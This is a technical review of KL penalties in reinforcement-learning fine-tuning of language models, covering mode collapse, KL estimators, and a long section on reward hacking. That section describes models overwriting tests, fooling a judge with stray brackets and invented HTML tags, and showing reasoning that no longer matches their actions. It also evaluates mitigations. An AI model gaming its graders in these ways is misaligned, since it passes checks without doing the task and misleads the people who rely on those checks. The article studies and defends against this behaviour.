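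With a reverse KL penalty, each gradient step moves the policy towards the closed-form optimum by reducing a reverse KL divergence. By contrast, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward does not, in general, reduce the forward KL divergence from any fixed target. To reduce it, a developer would have to draw samples from the target and train on them by maximum likelihood. Sampling directly from the target is usually impossible, but training only on high-scoring solutions approximates this training.

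### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that the optimum itself is varied. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), sets a threshold for a good output. Within each batch it picks the good output z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good output y the reward

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The bonus exactly cancels the disadvantage of a low reference probability. In the example with two equally rewarded solutions, the rare one receives an extra β log 9 (0.022 at β = 0.01), and both solutions have the same probability at the optimum. Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

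MARA also removes the penalty's protection against unlikely outputs that pass the threshold. If the checker wrongly accepts an exploit, that exploit gets a larger bonus the less likely it is under the reference model, and its target probability equals that of the most common correct solution. The method therefore suits tasks where developers trust the checker.

The first version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives results for three kinds of task. In the simplest, a 3-billion-parameter model had to answer with a random number, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for any valid answer. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which was the more likely answer from the base model. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

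The objective alone cannot explain the runs that collapsed to 2, because its optimum never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. Chance is a plausible cause, since a policy that happens to sample one answer more often also reinforces it more often.

The second task was open-ended conversation, with a learned reward model for training and a different one for testing. The last column is an estimate of how many of ten answers to the same prompt were truly distinct.

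| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (similar to GRPO) | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

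MARA with forward KL did best on the test reward and on distinct answers. With reverse KL, the gain in distinct answers was about equal to the standard error of 0.25. Neither version restored the base model's variety of meaning.

In drug design, using MARA to modify REINVENT's rewards produced small gains. With 10,000 evaluations and the usual score weight of 128, MARA found 6,834 molecules scoring above 0.8 on one task, compared with REINVENT's 6,569. On a second task, it found 5,635, compared with 5,433. MARA's molecules covered fewer distinct chemical regions on the first task, 59 compared with 67. At a score weight of 256, REINVENT found more molecules than MARA on the second task.

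*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the objective, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts this loss and so needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, which raises the reward for rare good outcomes. The KL penalty then only has to keep the policy close to the reference model. ORGAN uses a cruder form of this correction, dividing the reward by the number of copies.

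### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

Dymetman studies the case where every reward is 0 or 1. As the KL penalty's weight β shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers kept in their original proportions. Of all the policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the lowest KL divergence from the reference.

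If the reference model is right with probability A, the optimum at coefficient β is right with probability

μ = A e^(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A e^(1/β) )

To reach 90% accuracy, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it. A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a single β sets very different target accuracies for different problems.

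This changes when the network cannot represent the filtered model. Producing solutions that are correct for different reasons may require the network to coordinate choices far apart in the text, whereas repeating one solution only requires memorising a sequence. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman argues that training then tends towards a few memorised solutions, but describes this as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

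In a toy example of this argument, the model produces three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
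| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. Dymetman shows that a policy with the same restriction could come much closer to it, but that policy is correct only 39% of the time. Much of the loss in variety is therefore necessary for a model with so little memory to be accurate.

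The last stage of the collapse has another cause, which is the path that training takes. A policy that repeats its first token twice is always correct and can produce 000, 111 and 222. Keeping all three gives a lower KL divergence than keeping only 000, so it scores better on the penalised objective at every β, but gradient training still ended at 000. Dymetman saw a similar collapse even when the policy could represent the filtered model, because a strong early push for accuracy sent training towards a few answers. A small β can therefore cause collapse through the path of training as well as through limits on what the model can represent.

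### ARMOR: adding the reference model's correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested larger coefficients on a real reasoning model. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems peaked. When they continued training without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training problems kept rising while AIME accuracy fell. The reward measured correctness on both sets of problems, so the model was failing to generalise, not exploiting a faulty proxy.

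They then restarted training from the peak checkpoint, using it as the reference model, and tried four values of β. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference led to rapid deterioration.

After 100 steps, the researchers measured the divergence in both directions. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The policy now produced solutions typical of the reference model, but it rarely produced some of the solutions that the reference model did. Dropping some outputs adds little to the reverse KL, so a policy can lose variety and still keep the penalty small.

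ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. For each problem, the policy generates all but one of the solutions in a group. The researchers get the last one, which they call an anchor sample, by sampling from the reference model and discarding wrong answers, so it comes from what Dymetman calls the filtered model. A solution that the policy has stopped producing can therefore still appear in training and earn a reward. DDRL similarly protected image generators by training them on pictures from the original model.

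The second part of ARMOR changes how far one update may go. PPO and its relatives limit the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, π_old. ARMOR calculates this ratio for a mixture of the policy and the reference model, with a share α for the policy. If the ordinary limit on an increase is a factor of 1 + ε, the new upper limit is

(1 + ε) π_old + ε ((1 − α)/α) π_ref

With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a token that has fallen to a probability of 0.01 could normally rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies. If the reference model gives it 0.3, ARMOR lets it rise to 0.027, so the policy can recover a forgotten choice more quickly.

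The table compares each baseline at its best checkpoint with the same model after further training with ARMOR. QAE is a variant of DAPO that calculates advantages differently. The mathematics scores are averages over two years of AIME and AMC, an easier contest.

| Starting point | Mathematics, single attempt | Mathematics, pass@16 | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 38.3 → 42.5 |
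| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 56.8 → 56.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 70.6 → 72.2 | 49.9 → 56.3 |

Accuracy rose, and average pass@16 rose by less than two points. The policies therefore did not lose coverage, but the small gain suggests that ARMOR mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. The researchers chose checkpoints by their 2024 AIME scores, which biases that part of the average upward. Single-attempt scores on the 2025 AIME, which was not used to choose checkpoints, also rose, by 2.9 and 6.4 points for the two DAPO models.

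Testing the parts separately supports the explanation. With the mixed ratio but no anchor samples, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose above 40% and then collapsed. Training with only the anchor samples was stable, but accuracy levelled off lower. The gains were smallest with QAE, which gives about 80% of samples an advantage of zero and so often discards the anchor samples. The forward KL was also larger in those runs.

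ARMOR needs extra sampling to find correct anchors, and it skips problems where the reference model produces none. It also worked best when the researchers reset the reference model periodically, so it does not preserve the original model's solutions indefinitely.

### Where the KL penalty still helps

A penalty strong enough to discourage collapse sacrifices little accuracy on problems the base model already solves often, but it blocks most of the learning on hard ones. Under Dymetman's formula at β = 1, a model that starts at 90% accuracy on a problem can reach 96%, and its correct solutions keep their original proportions. One that starts at 10% reaches only 23%. The filtered model diverges from the base model by 0.1 nats in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

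Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems with KL penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. In the stable runs, smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy.

A KL penalty can be worth using when the training samples are out of date. To save time, large training runs often generate solutions with a slightly older copy of the policy while the newest copy learns. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with a well-implemented one at β = 0.005. They measured accuracy on new puzzles, not variety, but a policy that breaks down loses variety too.

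### How a penalty can have the wrong gradient

Nobody can sum over every possible solution, so programs estimate the KL divergence from the policy's samples. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), the common estimators are

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

On average, k1 equals the reverse KL, but its individual values vary widely and can be negative. The average of ρ over the policy's samples is 1, so k3 has the same average as k1, but its individual values are never negative. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL.

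A training program can subtract an estimate of the KL divergence from the reward and treat it as a constant, or add the estimate to the training loss and differentiate it. The second method can give the wrong gradient even if the estimate is correct on average.

The true gradient has to account for a change in how often the policy produces each output. The product rule gives

∇KL(π||π_ref) = Σ_y ∇π(y) [ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] = E_{y ~ π}[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ∇log π(y) ]

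The 1 disappears because the probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting k1 from the reward produces exactly this gradient. But if the program differentiates k1 in the loss, the reference model drops out, since it does not depend on the policy's parameters. What remains is

E_{y ~ π}[ ∇log π(y) ] = Σ_y ∇π(y) = 0

The average gradient is zero whatever the reference model is. The supposed penalty adds noise and nothing else.

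To see how much the choice matters, suppose a policy with two possible answers gives answer A 90% of the time, while the reference model gives each answer half the time. The table shows the gradient of each penalty with respect to A's log-odds. A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on fresh samples.

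| Estimator and place | Gradient in the example | What it is the gradient of | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.20 | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.20 | Reverse KL | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |

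With k3 in the reward, the penalty in this example has the wrong sign and pushes the policy further towards A, because its extra term rewards a rise in forward KL. This fits the collapse Shah and colleagues saw at every coefficient they tried.

GRPO normally puts k3 in the loss, but Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward gave better results on all their tests. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on university physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty, since the same β can penalise more strongly with k3, as in the example, and smaller coefficients generally gave higher accuracy.

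Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, and they recommend either. They also show that k3 in the loss gives the wrong gradient when the policy is far from the reference model. If the policy makes an output 1,000 times more likely than the reference model does, the correct gradient gives that sample a weight of 6.9, but k3 gives it a weight of about 1. If the policy makes the output 1,000 times less likely, the weights are −6.9 and −999. The k3 penalty therefore only weakly discourages outputs the policy repeats too often, and it causes a very large update on the rare occasions when the policy samples an output it has made too rare.

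These equivalences hold only for samples from the current policy. Each sample from an older copy needs a weight to correct for the difference between the two policies, and Liu and colleagues say that programs with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this weight.

Huang and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to reverse KL, but their main runs used the k3 estimator in the loss, and the average gradient of k3 is that of forward KL for each token. They report the same outcome with k2, so the failure does not depend on the direction of the KL alone. Both estimators use only the policy's own samples, which seldom include a solution that the policy now gives very low probability. Anchor samples come from the reference model, so they can still include it.

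## Language models that exploit graders and tests: the KL penalty against alternatives

A language model trained against a flawed grader can earn reward by exploiting the flaws instead of doing the task, for example by overwriting the tests that check its code. A KL penalty sometimes prevents this, but in several experiments models exploited the grader at every coefficient the researchers tried. Some newer constraints have done better, mostly in experiments on small models. They favour solutions whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly, refresh the reference model during training, or apply the KL penalty only to the model's predictions on the prompt.

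### What the penalty does with wrong answers that pass

If a grader gives 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest, an accepted exploit earns as much as an honest solution. At the KL optimum, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies from the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) conclude in *Wrong the Same Way* that the share of wrong answers among those a flawed grader accepts is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β.

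The harm this does depends on the problem. Suppose the reference model produces a certain exploit 1% of the time on each of two problems. It solves the easier one without the exploit 20% of the time and the harder one 0.1% of the time.

| Setting | Easier problem: honest | Easier problem: exploit | Harder problem: honest | Harder problem: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
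| β = 1 | 40% | 2% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 9% | 91% |

Honest solutions stay twenty times as common as the exploit on the easier problem. On the harder one, the exploit is ten times as common as honest solutions, so a policy that learns to pass the grader does so mostly by cheating. The larger coefficient keeps cheating rare but also prevents nearly all honest learning.

Actual training can depart from this optimum in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. The model had only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each of 64 problems, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before reward training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training without a KL penalty, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted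 wrong answer, but rose to 16.0% when all 64 problems shared the same one.

The second figure is uncertain, because ten runs ended anywhere between 2% and 56%. At three times the learning rate, however, all ten runs with a shared wrong answer ended well above their starting point, by 60 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues explain that this happens because the problems share the network's parameters. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely everywhere. When they gave each problem its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer no longer made a difference. An exploit that works on every task, such as overwriting the tests, is therefore more dangerous than many separate errors in the grader.

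A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes more generally that the penalty limits how much a policy changes, but not the direction of the change. The penalty only guarantees that the policy will rarely exploit the grader if the reference model rarely does so and the divergence stays small.

At the usual coefficients, that guarantee rules nothing out. If training follows the penalised objective exactly, the objective never falls below its starting value, so β times the KL divergence cannot exceed the gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is then at most 1/β, which is 50 nats at β = 0.02. A divergence of K nats can change the probability of an exploit by at most √(K/2), and this limit is below 1 only when K is below 2. Guaranteeing such a small divergence in advance requires a β above 0.5.

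### KL penalties against flawed judges and tests

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested KL penalties with the coefficient β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the training judge was a 14-billion-parameter model that gave scores without reasoning first. The researchers used a separate, much larger judge to measure the true quality of the answers. By that judge's scores, the policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every coefficient. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward.

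Models have also exploited tests despite a KL penalty, as Damani and colleagues found with small coefficients. In a preliminary investigation from June 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute found that 32-billion-parameter models trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) still learned to exploit known flaws in coding environments. The penalty also made the models' written reasoning match their actions less often.

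Some developers use a model's own certainty as the reward, which removes the need for a grader. The model can then raise its score by becoming more certain, whether or not it is right. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the resulting collapse but did not prevent it. The penalty kept the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter coding model somewhat more varied but did not make its final answers much more accurate. The researchers compared only this coefficient with no penalty, so a stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse longer.

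### Flat optima and accurate rewards

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to steer the policy towards answers that the proxy reward scores accurately, however far those answers are from the reference model. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with an odd arrangement of brackets, and low marks to almost the same answer without the brackets.

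Ackermann and colleagues' mathematical argument starts from a flat maximum, where small changes to the parameters hardly lower the average proxy reward. These small changes also change the policy's actions slightly, so similar actions should rarely get very different proxy scores. They then assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between two actions, so a proxy that gives very different scores to two similar actions must be wrong about at least one of them.

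The size of the error has a lower bound. Call two actions similar if the distance between them is at most δ, and choose a gap K larger than Lδ. Let P be the probability that two samples from the policy are similar but have proxy scores more than K apart. Then

excess loss ≥ 2 ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² P

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences between the policy's own samples than the true reward would. If similar answers differ by at most 0.5 in true reward, but a tenth of all pairs are similar answers with proxy scores more than 3 apart, the excess loss is at least 0.022. For comparison, random guessing has a loss of 0.69.

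The bound implies that a proxy with sharp peaks is inaccurate, but a proxy without them can still be wrong over a broad, flat area. The proof also assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, whereas text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore looked for the link in experiments on summarising Reddit posts, where a separate gold model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true preferences. As the gradient fell during a round of training, the sharpness of the solution and the proxy's prediction error on the policy's latest summaries fell too. In another run, a strong gradient penalty reduced that error below its value before training, which the researchers never saw with a KL penalty.

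### Computing the gradient penalty

Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the average proxy reward J:

J(θ) − (γ/2) ||∇J(θ)||²

At an exact maximum the gradient is zero whether the peak is sharp or flat, so the penalty has to work by changing the path that training takes. Differentiating it directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues estimate the result from two ordinary gradients. With the training loss ℓ = −J, they calculate

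g_1 = ∇ℓ(θ)

g_2 = ∇ℓ(θ + ε g_1)

and update the model with

g = g_1 + (γ/ε)(g_2 − g_1)

The program first generates and scores a batch of answers and calculates g_1. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, calculates g_2 from the same answers, and restores the original parameters before making the update.

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the two g_1 terms cancel and the update is g_2, apart from some clipping. The model learns from the gradient at a slightly worse point nearby, as in sharpness-aware minimisation, an established technique in supervised learning. If the reward depends on a very precise setting of the parameters, the gradient at that nearby point will be quite different.

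The method needs no reference model. On one set of mathematics problems, it increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the answers.

### A small judge for school arithmetic

To test the method against an exploitable grader, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also received smaller rewards for following the required format.

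Without regularisation, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The table shows final accuracy on test problems, including for runs trained with an exact answer check instead of the judge.

| Training | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, exact check |
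|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The larger policy failed almost completely without the KL penalty and made a useful gain with it. Gradient regularisation added another 12 points. For the smaller policy, the KL penalty kept the judge's scores at a more reasonable level but barely improved final accuracy. Even with gradient regularisation, both policies did worse with the judge than unregularised policies did with an exact check, so improving the grader still helped more than improving the constraint.

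The true reward was independent of the judge, but the comparison between the penalties is somewhat uneven. Ackermann and colleagues tuned neither γ nor the KL coefficient, β = 0.05, for this task, but they tried two learning rates with gradient regularisation and mention no such search for the KL penalty. At β = 0.05 the smaller policy lost 8 points even with an exact check, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for the policy to learn the task itself. The results for the larger policy also come from single runs.

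The type of exploit may explain why a KL penalty worked here and failed with other graders. A reference model rarely produces strings of brackets and made-up tags, so a policy that relies on them incurs a high penalty. The penalty is probably much lower for a few lines of ordinary code that alter a test, and a fluent but empty answer may not be unusual enough to be penalised much at all.

Ackermann and colleagues note that their method, gradient regularisation, could backfire if the proxy reward has a flat but incorrect maximum. It could steer the policy towards that maximum, where the small gradient would wrongly suggest that there was no problem. They did not observe this and know of no proxy reward with such a maximum, but coding tests could plausibly have one. A program that overwrites its tests passes whatever the rest of its code looks like, so thousands of slightly different versions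 earn full reward. Their experiments did not include this kind of exploit.

### Reference models that move

Developers had already begun to loosen the KL penalty by changing its reference during training. Elastic Reset, a 2023 method, keeps a moving average of the policy's parameters. At regular intervals it replaces the policy with this average, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and then resets the average to the initial model.

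Later methods instead update the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* introduced TR-DPO, a version of DPO that does this, and reported that policies stayed good even far from the initial model. Ackermann and colleagues studied the corresponding change to GRPO, which they call reference resets. About every 200 steps, they copied the current policy and used the copy as the reference for the KL penalty.

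The table shows how often each policy's answers beat the reference answers in the dataset. The gold model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1-Nano judged the answers to general requests.

| Task and policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | – |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | – |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | – |
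| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | – |
| General requests, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| General requests, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| General requests, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

This comparison is fairer to the KL penalty than the arithmetic experiment was, because the researchers searched for a good β for each method and model size. Resets greatly improved three of the four summarising policies, but made little difference or did harm on general requests. TR-DPO's updates changed DPO's win rates on the summaries by less than two points in either direction.

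Gradient regularisation did best on general requests at all three sizes, but the results varied a lot when Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5B policy with new reward models. Over three repetitions, win rates averaged 30.4% with the KL penalty, 30.6% with resets and 32.6% with gradient regularisation. Resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. GPT-4.1-Nano had also labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models, so the win rates measure how well each policy matched that model's judgements rather than people's.

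As with GARDO's refreshed reference, five rounds at β = 0.3 with resets between them have the same theoretical optimum as one run at β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings for Pythia 1B. The proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Gradually lowering β during training also helped, but less.

They conclude that resets work by regularising the gradient. Each round continues after the reward stops rising, and the policy then settles into a flatter region where the proxy is more accurate. The next round starts from there. The measurements during training fit this account, but they are correlations, and the account does not explain why resets stopped helping on general requests.

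A reference can also move continuously. In Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, the reference model's parameters are a moving average of the policy's:

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

Their analysis shows what this kind of reference can and cannot prevent. Suppose the reward keeps pushing the parameters in one direction with a constant gradient g, α is the learning rate, and λ measures how quickly the KL divergence grows in that direction. The distance between policy and reference then settles at

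αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

and it follows that the policy keeps moving, by

αg × (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

at every update. With a frozen reference, η is 1 and the movement eventually stops. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the policy moves at half its unpenalised speed for as long as the reward keeps pushing.

A moving reference therefore protects against sudden changes and unstable training, but it doesn't limit total drift. It can even make the KL penalty discourage the policy from dropping an exploit. If the initial model cheats 1% of the time, a policy that always cheats has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from it. If the developers reset the reference after cheating has reached 90%, the same policy is only 0.1 nats from the new reference, while a policy that never cheats is 2.3 nats away. Developers who use resets have to check for exploits before each one.

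Zhang and Ba's results concern ordinary learning rather than exploitation. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model that used a search engine to answer questions improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark. These gains come from both the moving reference and a more precise estimate of the KL divergence.

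### A penalty on the prompt alone

A language model predicts the next token at every position in a text, including the prompt, although it generates only the response. Prompt KL regularisation, presented in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* at a workshop of the 2026 ICML conference, penalises changes in the predictions on the prompt:

Σ_t KL between π(· | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) and π_ref(· | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

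where x_1, x_2 and so on are the prompt's tokens. The response is free to change in any way that raises the reward.

On three tasks with exploitable rewards, models trained with this penalty cheated less than 3% of the time, while models trained the standard way cheated up to 100% of the time. True accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the researchers did not change the reward or the environment.

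The objective alone can't explain this result, because a policy could cheat in every response and still have zero penalty if its predictions on the prompt didn't change. The effect must come from how the network computes its responses. As a model reads a prompt, it forms internal activations that represent the task, and its response depends on them. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to cheat largely by changing this representation, for instance from "solve this problem" to "pass this check". The penalty discourages such a change because the same activations also produce the predictions on the prompt.

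Two further experiments support the explanation. Adjusting the activations on the prompt reduced cheating with less loss of accuracy than adjusting those on the response. Copying prompt activations from one model into another could also transfer or reduce cheating.

The penalty does not constrain the response, so it protects against the exploit only while honest solutions are easier to learn than some other route to the exploit. A larger network or a longer run might learn to cheat without changing its predictions on the prompt, and three tasks are too few to show how likely that is. The method would also do little if the reference model already represented the task as passing a check.

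### Constraints that need some knowledge of the exploit

Fewer developers now rely on a fixed reference model. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that the KL penalty is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools. The developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 left it out. In TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so its developers set β to zero. Many recipes instead limit the difference between the policy being trained and the slightly older copy that generated the samples. Like a moving reference, this stabilises training without limiting total drift.

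Lambert attributes the change partly to checkable rewards, which are harder to over-optimise. But if the model can tamper with the check, developers need another source of information about which behaviour is honest.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* uses the directions in which the parameters change. Runs that ended in reward hacking changed direction much more than clean runs did. The paper proposes removing the part of each gradient that lies outside a set of trusted directions, which requires a clean reference for those directions.

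*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests more direct remedies on number puzzles that the model solves by writing a program. The model can cheat only by editing a file, either the tests or the solution's rules, so comparing the files before and after detects every case. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model cheated let true performance keep improving. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating by a 7-billion-parameter model on two other programming benchmarks, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

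Removing cheating examples from the data used for fine-tuning before reward training also worked. Cheating stayed close to zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78. Unlike a larger β, this changes the reference model itself, and so changes the share of wrong answers that a KL-penalised policy would inherit from it.

Filtering requires someone to verify each example once, and the reward penalty requires a detector that works throughout training. In these puzzles, comparing files is enough for both. A judge of essays or open-ended advice has no files to compare, so a constraint that works without a detector would be especially useful there.
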